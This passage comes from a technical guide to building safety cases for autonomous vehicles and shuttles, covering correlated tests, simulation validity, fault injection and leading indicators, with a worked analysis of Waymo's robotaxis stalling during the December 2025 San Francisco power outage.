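*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. A system may stay for a while in conditions that make it fail, as when a car drives through a long storm. An initial failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely, or the system's environment may get steadily harder. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes leads to claims that are much too confident. In some scenarios, a perfect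 record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, perhaps because a long run without failures could also mean that successes cluster.

Trials in one city share infrastructure as well as software. Suppose a robotaxi fleet copes with a power cut only where the mobile phone masts have backup batteries. Fifty-nine clean drills in a city with batteries would all depend on the same masts. They would count as only one trial for a claim about cities in general, and the upper bound on the failure rate after one clean trial is 95%.

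Spreading the drills across cities helps. Suppose the company runs ten drills in each of six cities, and results within a city have a correlation of 0.5. A common correction from survey sampling makes these equivalent to 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 11, independent drills, which gives a bound of about 24%. One drill in each of 60 cities would give a bound of 5%. Safety-case writers should therefore list what the trials have in common, such as the masts, the season, the control-room shift and the fire crew, and vary whatever could affect the result.

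Many systemic causes can't be tested by direct experiment, such as switching off the power in 60 cities, so the author has to combine several kinds of evidence, none of which would be enough on its own.

### Why a simulation needs its own argument

A simulation can put six shuttles, 400 people and a fire engine on the loop a thousand times in one night. But an error in the simulation's model affects every run, so the runs can't be counted as a thousand real-world trials.

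Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of how simulated driving differs from real driving. They explain that a simulator that is easier than real driving gives engineers false confidence, while one that produces failures that would not occur on the road makes them waste time on defects that do not exist. Although 94% of the studies reported some kind of validation or measurement, only 61 used measures from more than one family, such as both sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that each simulation needs to be evaluated for the specific claim it supports. Realistic images, for example, do not establish that a car that passes in simulation would also pass on the road.

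Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving vehicles, has published one of the more concrete arguments for a simulator. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* describes how the company records all of a real truck's sensor data on a motorway, copies one moment of the recording into the simulator, and lets a virtual truck drive on from there. Waabi then measures how far the virtual drive departs from the real one. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the simulator achieved a "realism score" of 99.7%.

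Other researchers compare statistics. One method requires simulated traffic to match real traffic in crash and near-miss rates, speeds, following distances and how often drivers give way. Waabi objects that engineers can't tell from similar averages whether the simulator is realistic enough to expose a specific weakness. That is a good argument for a single vehicle, but a crowd leaving a burning building would never walk the same way twice, so comparing statistics makes more sense for crowds.

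The company produced the 99.7% figure from its own test. Axios also quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who asks where the "ground truth" is when one AI system tests another. The pairing with real drives answers part of his question, but only for situations that a real truck has recorded. It gives little support to a simulation of a power cut with hundreds of vehicles, because there is no recorded power cut to compare it with.

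A simulation's error must be small enough for the claim it supports. Suppose two operators must clear six shuttles from the fire lane within four minutes, and a simulation predicts that they will take three. The company cannot stage a fire, but it can run real drills with two, three and four shuttles and simulate the same drills. If the real drills take up to 20% longer than the simulated ones, the prediction for six shuttles rises to at most three minutes 36 seconds, which is within the limit. If they take 40% longer, it rises to four minutes 12 seconds, and the simulation no longer supports the claim. The author must also justify assuming that the error does not grow between four shuttles and six.

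Testing a real car among virtual ones can narrow the gap between simulation and real driving. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a test site that does this, which lets an organisation test with more vehicles than it owns. However, the platform does not yet have a numerical measure of how closely its simulation matches reality.

Regulators are starting to demand such arguments. The same paper reports that several UN vehicle regulations accept virtual tests as evidence only if the manufacturer validates them against physical tests at the same facility. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules for automated driving require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set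 of simulation tools. For the shuttle, one such limitation might be that the simulated pedestrians do not learn.

### Break something, add load, call the fire brigade

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the control works. It produces in an afternoon a situation that might otherwise take years to occur. It can mislead because testers tend to choose isolated faults. Boeing's simulator sessions, for example, moved the stabiliser without the false sensor reading and the alarms it triggers.

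Suppose the control room sends each shuttle a message every second, and a shuttle parks itself after missing five in a row. When testers unplug the network, the shuttle starts to park five seconds later. In a real evacuation, hundreds of people are on their phones and the network slows down without failing completely. If the network loses half the messages at random, the shuttle will take 62 seconds on average to miss five in a row. The operator's video may be useless for that whole minute, which is a quarter of the time available to clear the fire lane. Testers should therefore try partial faults as well as total ones.

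Degraded inputs need their own credibility check. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on artificial rain in driving-sensor tests, distinguishes comparing simulated conditions with real ones from comparing how a system performs in each. The distinction matters if the shuttle's detector misses 2% of pedestrians under sprinklers and 6% in natural rain of the same nominal intensity. The sprinklers may deliver the right amount of water, but the drops could be the wrong size or fall too close to the camera.

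Load tests raise the demand until the service can no longer meet it. Testers should raise it beyond the number in the claim, because a control room that handles six shuttles in three minutes 50 seconds has almost no margin, and a pass mark alone would not show that. They should also avoid spacing the demand too evenly. A single operator who takes a minute per call has no queue if a call arrives exactly every 90 seconds. If calls arrive at random with the same average gap, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of one minute before the operator answers. Real calls would bunch even more after a fire alarm.

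A live exercise involves the organisations that the company does not control. It is the best way to find problems between parts that exchange no signals. The fire crew may not know how to release a shuttle's brakes, or the hospital may lock the gate that the operators plan to move the shuttles through. A simulation would include the locked gate only if someone had thought of it.

But people who know the date of an exercise prepare for it. They put the best crew on duty, charge the batteries and open the gate in advance. Unannounced exercises at awkward hours are much more informative, but they are harder to organise and there are few of them. With one drill every three months, the hospital would need almost 15 years to complete 59, and it would have replaced the shuttles by then.

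Exercises can therefore refute a claim quickly but can rarely support a low failure rate. The hospital learns more from each one if it records the time taken as well as whether the drill passed. Ten drills that finish between two minutes 40 seconds and three minutes suggest a comfortable margin, whereas ten that finish between three minutes 30 seconds and three minutes 58 seconds suggest a narrow one. Turning those times into a probability requires an assumption about how slow a drill could be, which ten drills can't verify.

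### Prove a simple limit

For some controls, engineers can replace sampling with proof. The campus charging controller has to keep the total draw of 40 vehicle chargers from exceeding 500 kW. Suppose it switches on another 22 kW charger only if the new total would be no more than 500 kW. The total starts at zero, switching a charger off can only reduce it, and the rule prevents any addition that would break the limit. The total therefore never exceeds 500 kW, whatever the charging agents request and in whatever order. The controller can run at most 22 chargers at once, which draw 484 kW.

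No number of test nights could establish that for every possible sequence of requests. In a related point about driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a safety subsystem with a simple job, such as stopping the car, might avoid learned components and so still be verifiable by conventional methods.

However, the proof depends on its assumptions. If worn chargers draw 25 kW each, 22 of them draw 550 kW and the controller's calculation is wrong. A controller that reads the total from a meter removes the assumption about each charger's draw, but it depends on the meter and on how quickly it can switch chargers off. Engineers have to test those parts physically.

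A proof can also establish the wrong property. It reduces doubt about whether a control meets its specification, but it cannot show that the specification is right. For example, engineers could have proved that the A320's thrust reversers never unlocked until both landing-gear legs were compressed. That would have been true throughout the landing at Warsaw, including the nine seconds when the aircraft needed the reversers and they were still locked.

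### Learn from incidents and service

An incident is strong evidence that a cause exists and can lead to harm, but weak evidence about how often the cause occurs, because people investigate dramatic events and overlook near misses. It also doesn't show that a repair works, so engineers have to test that by recreating the incident with the repaired system.

Waymo put simulated versions of its cars into reconstructions of fatal collisions (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*). In the 16 conflicts where the Waymo software controlled the responding vehicle, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for a model of an attentive human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* reports that the company draws the dangerous situations for its wider testing from human driving data,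 its own test data and experts' knowledge of the design.

These results bear on a claim about how one car responds when another driver makes a dangerous move. They would have been the same even if 100 Waymo cars were likely to block a street together. Crashes between human drivers are also unlikely to reveal that problem, because human drivers don't all stop for the same reason at the same moment. The expert knowledge in Waymo's list could help identify it, if the experts consider the fleet as well as the individual car.

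Field data come from real roads, so nobody has to argue that the conditions were realistic. Waymo told Axios that over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had ten times fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers. The comparison comes from the company's own peer-reviewed research and is relevant to the risk of ordinary crashes. To assess a systemic cause, someone has to search the same records for every time the cause was present, such as when several cars stopped within 200 metres of one another, and find out what happened next.

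If such moments are rare, counts of more common events may be poor evidence about them. Companies have often reported, for example, how far their cars travel between disengagements, when a human driver takes over. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) warns that the relation between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in difficult, rare cases. Zhao and colleagues likewise advise against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, though they think it is useful for planning. Similarly, the number of times one shuttle needs help on a quiet day is weak evidence about a day when all six need it.

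### Burton's evidence for learned components

A single overall score is particularly unhelpful when a systemic cause involves a learned component. Burton organises the evidence around a causal chain that starts with the cause of a weakness in the model, such as training data with too few low-sun scenes, and leads through that weakness to an unsafe action. Each of Burton's four categories of evidence concerns a different part of the chain.

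| Category | What engineers examine | For the shuttle in a low sun |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct measurement | How often the complete learned system, including its checks, breaks its requirement | Missed pedestrians in a sample that matches real conditions on the loop |
| 2. Weaknesses in the model | Where errors cluster, and whether small changes to an input cause them | The miss rate in a low sun, and the longest run of missed images |
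| 3. Operation-time measures | The share of dangerous errors that something catches in service | The share of the camera's low-sun misses that the lidar catches |
| 4. Design-time measures | Changes to the data, the model or the conditions of use | More low-sun images in training, or no service near sunset |

Suppose the camera misses 5% of pedestrians when the sun is low, and the lidar catches 80% of those misses. Together they miss 5% × 20%, or 1%. To meet a limit of 0.1%, engineers could raise the share of the camera's misses that the lidar catches to 98%, or retrain the camera's detector until it misses only 0.5% of pedestrians. But a retrained detector will miss different pedestrians, perhaps ones the lidar also tends to miss, so testers would have to measure the lidar's share again.

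Burton's scheme also prevents the common mistake of treating a design-time measure as evidence of safety in itself. Adding 10,000 low-sun images, for example, counts as evidence only when measurements from the first two categories show that the misses have fallen. The confidence scores that many detectors attach to their results also need testing before they count as evidence. If a system slows down whenever the score is low, testers should check that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct.

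Even with evidence from all four categories, the author must infer real performance from limited samples. Burton calls this a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible. His formula for the measured failure rate treats all sampled inputs as equally likely, so a sample with too few sunsets will make the rate look too low. His pedestrian-detector example lists suitable measures but contains no test results.

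### Match the evidence to the cause

Before paying for a test, the author can write down the result they would expect if the cause were uncontrolled. If that is also the result they hope to get, the test would be weak evidence that the cause is controlled, and the money is better spent on other evidence. The table gives a starting point for the causes in the shuttle, hospital and motorway examples.

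| Systemic cause | Strongest feasible evidence | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several shuttles need the same operators at once | Unannounced drills with all six shuttles, and load tests beyond six | Few drills, all on one campus |
| Two organisations each expect the other to act | A live exercise in which nobody tells them who should act | People prepare if they learn the date |
| A power cut affects a whole robotaxi fleet | Partial and total network faults, with a simulation checked against smaller real drills | Too few real power cuts to check the full simulation |
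| False alarms teach nurses to skip patients who look well | Ward records of examinations after each alert | Nurses behave differently while someone is measuring |
| Two detectors miss the same pedestrian | Joint misses in each kind of scene | The hardest scenes supply the fewest examples |
| Small errors add up between components | Tests of the connected components with realistic errors inserted | Inserted errors are tidier than real ones |
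| Visitors learn to step in front of shuttles | Observations of the same places over several months | The habit may form after the study ends |
| Charging agents all draw power at once | Proof of the controller's limit, and a test at full demand | Chargers or meters may not match the assumptions |
| An update gives every vehicle the same weakness | A trial on a few vehicles in varied conditions | The trial misses rare and seasonal conditions |
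| Road rules and vehicle rules conflict | A comparison of the two sets of rules, and track tests with the actual signs | Either authority may change its rules later |

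## Worked example: a robotaxi fleet in a city blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some of them blocked an ambulance and fire crews. Waymo had designed its cars to cross dark signals, and they crossed thousands that day, so tests of a single car would not have predicted the stoppages.

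The case is documented well enough to trace one systemic cause from the system boundary to a leading indicator. A leading indicator is a quantity that staff measure in service to detect a weakening claim before anyone gets hurt.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo published its explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, three days later. According to Waymo, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage produced a spike in these requests, a backlog formed, and some cars stood still while waiting for an answer.

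The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing with the state regulator and the city's records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The last entry comes from text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
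|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation start to far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | A dispatcher sends out an ambulance, and a stopped Waymo car blocks it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff phone Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
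| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers phone about another car, which is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 p.m. | The dispatcher for the fire is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff phone again about the ambulance |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that "all locations are clear" |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City dispatchers phoned the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

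### Where the accounts differ

At first Waymo would not disclose how many cars had stopped. Its lawyer told the regulator in January that even the number was a trade secret, according to the transcript of CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Three weeks later the company released it. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars had spent time in the affected area and made a total of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

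The city's supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, published a summary, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and The Voice of San Francisco reported the testimony. The accounts disagree on several points.

| Question | Waymo | Others |
|---|---|---|
| When did the trouble start? | About 5 p.m. | "Almost immediately", according to the head of the city's emergency department |
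| How many cars stopped? | 1,593 stops, by some or all of 829 cars | More than 1,500 cars, according to SFCTA and KQED |
| How many did first responders move? | Two | At least four, according to SFMTA |
| When did it end? | Before 7 p.m. for the cars the mayor had reported | The city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. |

The second disagreement probably comes from a misreading. Waymo's spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The counts of retrieved cars nearly agree. Waymo told KQED of 62 retrievals by its own staff or tow trucks, SFCTA gives a total of at least 63, and SFMTA calculated that there could have been up to 64.

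The figure of 1,593 includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, as Waymo points out, but excludes every stop of less than two minutes. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) objected to this exclusion in its own filing because shorter stops can still cause long tailbacks. The alliance competes with Waymo for passengers, but its objection is sound.

The cause is less certain than the number. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out mobile phone networks, so the cars might have lost contact with the staff altogether. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly, which can make delays far worse than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo's account is the most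 detailed, but the surge it describes is also consistent with poor queue management.

Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Waymo has not released the number of requests or the response times. At the hearing it also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often its staff step in. Any model of the queue therefore has to use invented figures.

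### The queue in invented figures

An imaginary company runs 800 cars in a city. On an ordinary day, each car meets 0.05 dark traffic signals an hour, or one every 20 hours, and asks remote staff for confirmation at 10% of them. The whole fleet therefore sends 800 × 0.05 × 10%, or four requests an hour. The ten remote staff can each handle 20 requests an hour, or 200 in total, so they have plenty of time for other work.

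Then a third of the city loses power. About 270 cars are driving in that area, and each meets ten dark signals an hour. The cars request help at 10% of these signals, so together they send 270 × 10 × 10% = 270 requests an hour. The staff answer 200 an hour, so after one hour 70 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 70/200 of an hour, or 21 minutes.

This assumes that other cars keep driving into the dark area to replace the ones that are stuck. If none did, the backlog would level off at around 70, because a stationary car reaches no new signals. Even then, a quarter of the cars in the area would be stuck in the road until the power came back.

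Stopped cars also cause congestion, which leads other cars to request help. Suppose each car waiting at the start of an hour causes one extra request during that hour.

| Hours since the power cut | Cars waiting, without extra requests | Wait for a new request | Cars waiting, with extra requests | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 21 min | 70 | 21 min |
| 2 | 140 | 42 min | 210 | 63 min |
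| 3 | 210 | 63 min | 490 | 147 min |

After three hours, 490 cars are waiting and 270 are moving, together nearly the entire fleet. A real company would have to suspend its service long before that.

Four more staff would be enough on average, since 14 people can answer 280 requests an hour. But requests arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so the average wait would still be about five minutes. With 16 staff, it would be about 30 seconds. The company needs this spare capacity within minutes of a power cut.

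The model shows how a queue like this can grow, but it does not reproduce the real one. Waymo told the senator in its letter that it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars. At the pace assumed in the model, 70 people could answer 1,400 requests an hour, and no backlog would form. Either the real cars sent far more requests than the modeled ones, or each request took much longer, or most of the staff were unavailable. Waymo's logs would show which, and each would need a different fix.

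### Boundary, cause and path

The system boundary has to include the remote staff, the other cars on the same streets, the phone network, and the city's dispatchers and crews. The power cut affected several of these at once. Waymo had started sending cars back to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. Calls to the emergency number rose by about 40%, and calls to the fire department by 58%, so the city had a greater need for clear roads while the cars were blocking them.

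The safety case can treat the power company as outside the system if it assumes that "no power cut darkens more than a third of the city's signals." A large earthquake could make that assumption false. If the whole city went dark, the fleet in the model would send 800 requests an hour.

The guide word "path dependency" leads fairly directly to the cause. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and its lawyer said they had worked in earlier, smaller outages. A usable entry on the list of causes would be "requests rise with the number of dark signals, but the number of available staff does not rise as fast." Waymo disputes part of this. Its director of product management told the supervisors that the company forecasts demand and can add remote staff to match, but response times still grew on 20 December.

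Waymo's decision not to cancel trips immediately made matters worse. Its manager for incident response explained at the hearing that the company's protocol was to bring riders safely to their destinations. That protocol is sensible for each rider, but it kept cars in the dark area while the queue was growing.

| Step on the path | How someone could check it | Claim that interrupts it |
|---|---|---|
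| Cars meet many dark signals and send more requests than staff can answer | Compare requests and answers in the logs, hour by hour | Request rate |
| Cars wait for a reply in lanes and junctions | Plot where each waiting car stood | Behaviour without a reply |
| Stopped cars slow the traffic, so other cars ask for help too | Compare the requests near stopped cars with those elsewhere | Behaviour without a reply |
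| An ambulance or fire engine meets a stopped car and cannot pass | Match the dispatch records with the car logs | Clearing emergency routes |

### First claim: the request rate

The obvious control is to make the cars request help less often. If they requested it at 2% of dark signals instead of 10%, they would send 54 requests an hour during the power cut. Ten staff could answer those with almost no queue, and they could still handle the 160 an hour that the fleet would send if the whole city lost power.

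Waymo has done something similar. It told the regulator that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they make fewer requests. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in the Mass Transit article that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to proceed without a check.

But the checks were meant to stop cars from crossing when they should wait. The imaginary fleet crosses 2,700 dark signals an hour, and at the lower rate of checks it crosses 216 more of them without asking staff. If staff would have told the car to wait at one in 100 of those, about two cars an hour would enter a junction when they should have waited. The Taxi Workers Alliance cites social-media reports that some Waymo cars drove through dark junctions without stopping that evening. Nobody has verified these reports, but they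 describe the risk that fewer checks would bring.

Remote staff can make mistakes too, so their checks are not a guarantee. Companies say their cars ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) notes that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

The claim should therefore limit both the requests and the bad crossings:

> When up to a third of the city's traffic signals are dark, a fleet of up to 800 cars sends no more than 100 requests for help an hour, and at most one in 10,000 crossings of a dark signal makes another road user brake hard or swerve. The head of fleet operations is responsible for this claim. It is false if the fleet sends more than 100 requests in any hour of a test or a real power cut, or if, across all tests and real power cuts, more than one in 10,000 of these crossings makes another road user brake hard or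 swerve.

The limit of 100 is half of what the staff can answer, which leaves room for requests that come in bunches or have nothing to do with signals. The claim includes the fleet size because a fleet five times as large would again send 270 requests an hour, even if its cars asked at only 2% of signals.

Engineers can test the first half by replaying the recordings from 20 December through the new software and counting the requests. To test the second half, they can collect 1,000 recorded crossings where the old software asked for confirmation and the new software would not, and have experienced staff judge each one without knowing what the car did. If the staff would have said "wait" at 30 of them, the company has removed a check it needed. A replay cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a car that went instead of waiting, so some tests need real drivers on a closed track.

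According to KQED, Waymo said its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. Even if none of those crossings was bad, the record would only support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate of bad crossings is below about one in 2,300. Supporting a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crossings with no bad ones. Staff may also have confirmed many of the 7,000 crossings, which would make them weaker evidence about a car that decides alone.

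A good indicator is the share of dark signals at which cars send requests on ordinary days. The imaginary fleet meets 40 dark signals an hour, or 960 a day, so staff can measure the share every week. Multiplying the share by 2,700 predicts the number of requests in a power cut. At 2% the prediction is 54, and at 3.7% it reaches the limit of 100. If a software update raises the share from 2% to 3%, the company can react months before the next blackout. Waymo now has a useful alert for sudden surges in requests, but it goes off only after a surge has begun.

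The company should measure the share separately at night. Waymo attributes the 5 p.m. surge to the scale and persistence of the outage, but the sun also sets in San Francisco at about that time in late December. If darkness makes the cars less certain, a share measured mostly by day would be too low.

### Second claim: what a car does without a reply

Smith wrote that he did not know what a Waymo car does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop, he would class it as level 4, the level at which a car needs no human to fall back on. If it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better description. A claim could specify the answer:

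> If a car asks for help and gets no reply for 30 seconds, it moves out of any junction or traffic lane within another 90 seconds, using only its own computer. This holds at night, without a phone network, and with up to ten of the company's cars in the same street. The chief engineer owns the claim. The claim is false if any car is still in a lane two minutes after it asked for help.

This claim holds whatever prevented the reply, so it would have helped on 20 December under each of the explanations that people proposed.

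Waymo (2026) gives a median one-way delay between car and staff of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures measure only the signal's travel time, so they would be the same even if the car then waited 21 minutes in a queue for staff.

Testers can switch off the network on a closed track and time how long one car takes to reach the kerb, and should then repeat the test with ten cars. The first few cars will take the free spaces, and a car in the middle of a row cannot leave until its neighbours do. A photograph in the Taxi Workers Alliance's filing shows at least ten Waymo cars lined up on one street, and Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately.

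The engineers also need a map of kerb space at busy hours, because in the model 70 cars need somewhere to go after the first hour. The map has to exclude places such as the kerb in front of a fire station, where a car would be out of the traffic lane but would create a new hazard. Where there is no kerb space, the car needs another safe option, such as turning into a quieter street.

On ordinary days replies come quickly, so the company would rarely see this behaviour. It could withhold the reply from 20 empty cars a week, in quiet streets with a staff member nearby, and time how long each takes to leave the lane. If the slowest time rises from 60 seconds to 80, the claim is weakening even though every car still passes.

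### Third claim: clearing emergency routes

The first two controls will sometimes fail, and then a car may block an ambulance. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. That would have saved the dispatcher's 53 minutes, but a caller who gets through quickly may still have to wait for someone who can move the car. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only one team at Waymo, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle.

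The ambulance's timeline reveals another gap. The dispatcher sent it at 5:14 p.m., and the first call to Waymo came at 5:28 p.m. Even a perfect hotline could not have recovered the minutes that the crew had already lost. The clock in the claim should start when the ambulance stops:

> When one of the company's cars blocks an emergency vehicle, the car is out of the way within two minutes of the emergency vehicle's arrival, even while 200 other cars are waiting for help. The head of incident response owns the claim. It is false if any drill or real case takes longer.

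To meet that limit, the car has to react before anyone phones. It could recognise a siren behind it or act on the "avoid the area" messages the city already sends. Dispatchers sent two of these for the Grant Avenue fire, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., and a Waymo car still blocked the street. The fire and emergency departments have asked Waymo to feed the messages into its software, but its representative could not commit to that at the hearing. The hotline and the team that moves cars also need staff who never answer confirmation requests, or the same surge will delay both.

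Firefighters can move a car by hand as a last resort, but the claim should not rely on this because it takes the crew away from fighting fires. SFCTA reports that the city and Waymo agree that first responders have had to move cars too often.

The evidence should be an unannounced drill in which a real ambulance drives up behind a stopped car while testers fill the confirmation queue with 200 simulated requests. The fleet would have passed a drill without those requests even before 20 December. SFMTA has asked the regulator to make companies test their emergency plans with the city, on paper and, if the city requests it, on the road.

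As an indicator, the company can record how long first responders wait on the hotline in every incident, however small. The city had such a record from 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent a total of 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. The problem was solved only after the mayor sent a text. The calls were a warning, six months before the blackout, that the third claim was false.

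### How much of this is hindsight

All of this is much easier to write after the outage, because we now know which cause to examine. Beforehand, it would have been one entry among a hundred. The figures are also invented, and were chosen to produce a backlog. With 16 staff instead of ten, the same model would have predicted only short waits.

The earlier, smaller outages would have been misleadingly reassuring, because in the model the staff keep up on average as long as no more than 200 cars are in the blackout area. A company could get through 50 outages with 100 cars each and still have no evidence of what happens with 270. An engineer could have found the problem by multiplying four numbers, but only after thinking to consider what happens when every car needs confirmation at once.

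Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that covers overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and cars that obstruct the road. Smart Cities Dive reported that experts considered the failure foreseeable, although they said so only after it happened. An engineer cannot tell from general warnings like these which request to count, but the warnings would have justified spending a day on the calculations.

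An analyst can also look for a cause before anything has gone wrong, as with the red X on the motorway. Some companies plan robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals. The Taxi Workers Alliance quotes the city's warning that vehicles police and firefighters cannot move without towing could have much greater effects in an emergency. The analyst would add "a fire crew meets a stopped car that nobody on the scene can drive" to the list of causes. The company can test that before the first such car enters service by parking one in front of a fire engine and timing how long a tow truck takes to remove it.

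## Keep the claims true after deployment

A company might pass that towing test before launch and fail it a year later because its towing firm has moved to a depot across town, even though the car hasn't changed. Claims about interactions become false in this way because they depend on things that no component test covers, such as how many vehicles share an operator or what pedestrians have learned. Burton and McDermid think complexity limits our ability to write an argument before deployment that will stay valid. They recommend looking for flaws in the argument for as long as the system runs.

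The shuttle's fire-alarm claim may no longer hold even if every shuttle still passes its tests. Suppose that over two years the hospital buys two more shuttles, engineers retrain the detector so that shuttles stop for people further away, and builders move the assembly point next to the fire lane. The eight shuttles now use up all four minutes the operators have, and the crowd stands where the operators need to drive.

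The accident record would probably not reveal the problem. If an alarm empties the main building once in three years, the service could run that long without a working plan and still have no accidents. Accident counts are lagging indicators, which change only after someone gets hurt. They also leave out stranded cars that block a street without hitting anyone.

### Attach a number to each assumption

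The alternative is to measure the assumptions behind a claim. Each assumption needs a quantity that staff can observe, a warning level, a stop level, and a named person with a deadline. The list for the fire-alarm claim might begin like this.

| Assumption | Quantity | Warning level | Stop level | Who acts, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator moves a shuttle in a minute | Slowest time in each week's practice runs | 65 seconds | 76 seconds | Control-room supervisor, within a day |
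| Two operators are on duty | Operators at their desks | One has been away for 2 minutes | One has been away for 10 minutes | Shift leader, at once |
| The fire engine needs at least four minutes | Travel times from the fire station | 4 min 30 s | Under 4 min | Transport manager, within a week |

The stop level should come from the claim. Noticing the problem takes ten seconds, which leaves 230 seconds for each operator to move three shuttles, or about 76 seconds per shuttle. The warning level has to leave enough time for a repair. "Stop" means withdrawing the shuttles to where they block nothing, since halting them on the loop could cause the harm the claim is about.

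Leveson's *STPA Handbook* takes a similar approach. It treats a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption has failed or is weakening, and it draws those assumptions from the hazard analysis rather than from metrics the company already collects. It also recommends planning responses in advance. A shaping action, such as always scheduling two operators, keeps an assumption true. A hedging action, such as training ground staff to push shuttles, prepares for the assumption's failure. A signpost is a foreseeable event, such as an order for a seventh shuttle, that triggers a review.

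UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles, ties measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and a claim, so a reading beyond the threshold is evidence that the claim is false. Average journey time isn't an indicator until someone links it to a claim. Indicators can be leading or lagging, so a crash rate can be one.

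Burton and McDermid sort indicators by whether they observe the surroundings, people's interactions with the system, the technical system, or the safety case itself. A list of indicators for only the technical system would miss the assembly point and the habits of visitors. Burton and McDermid also ask how staff can tell a real change from a fluctuation that will correct itself, which is largely a statistical question.

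### Visitors who step out, measured weekly

As visitors learn that shuttles always stop, more of them step out in front of one. This could make false the claim that no shuttle blocks the emergency entrance for over 20 seconds. Suppose ten people are at the kerb there, and each one who steps out delays the shuttle by another four seconds. If six or more try to step out, the shuttle will block the entrance for over 20 seconds unless a steward holds people back.

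The indicator is the share of people within a metre of the kerb who step out when a shuttle is less than 20 metres away. Someone counts 200 people a week on video from a fixed camera. The shuttle's own detector would be a poor substitute, because retraining it could change the count even if people's behaviour stayed the same.

In the first month the share is 10%. The transport manager sets the warning level at 15%, or 30 people out of 200, and the stop level at 20%.

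| True share who step out | How often six or more of ten do | Chance of a warning in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 pass in 6,800 | 1.6% |
| 15% | 1 pass in 720 | 53% |
| 20% | 1 pass in 160 | 97% |
| 33% | 1 pass in 13 | Almost 100% |

Doubling the share makes long waits more than 40 times as common, so the manager can spot a rise in the share while long waits are still rare. The false-alarm rate is 1.6%, or about one week in 60. A warning level of 12% would catch a rise sooner but would also cause a false alarm about one week in five, and the manager might learn to ignore the warnings, as the nurses ignored the sepsis alert.

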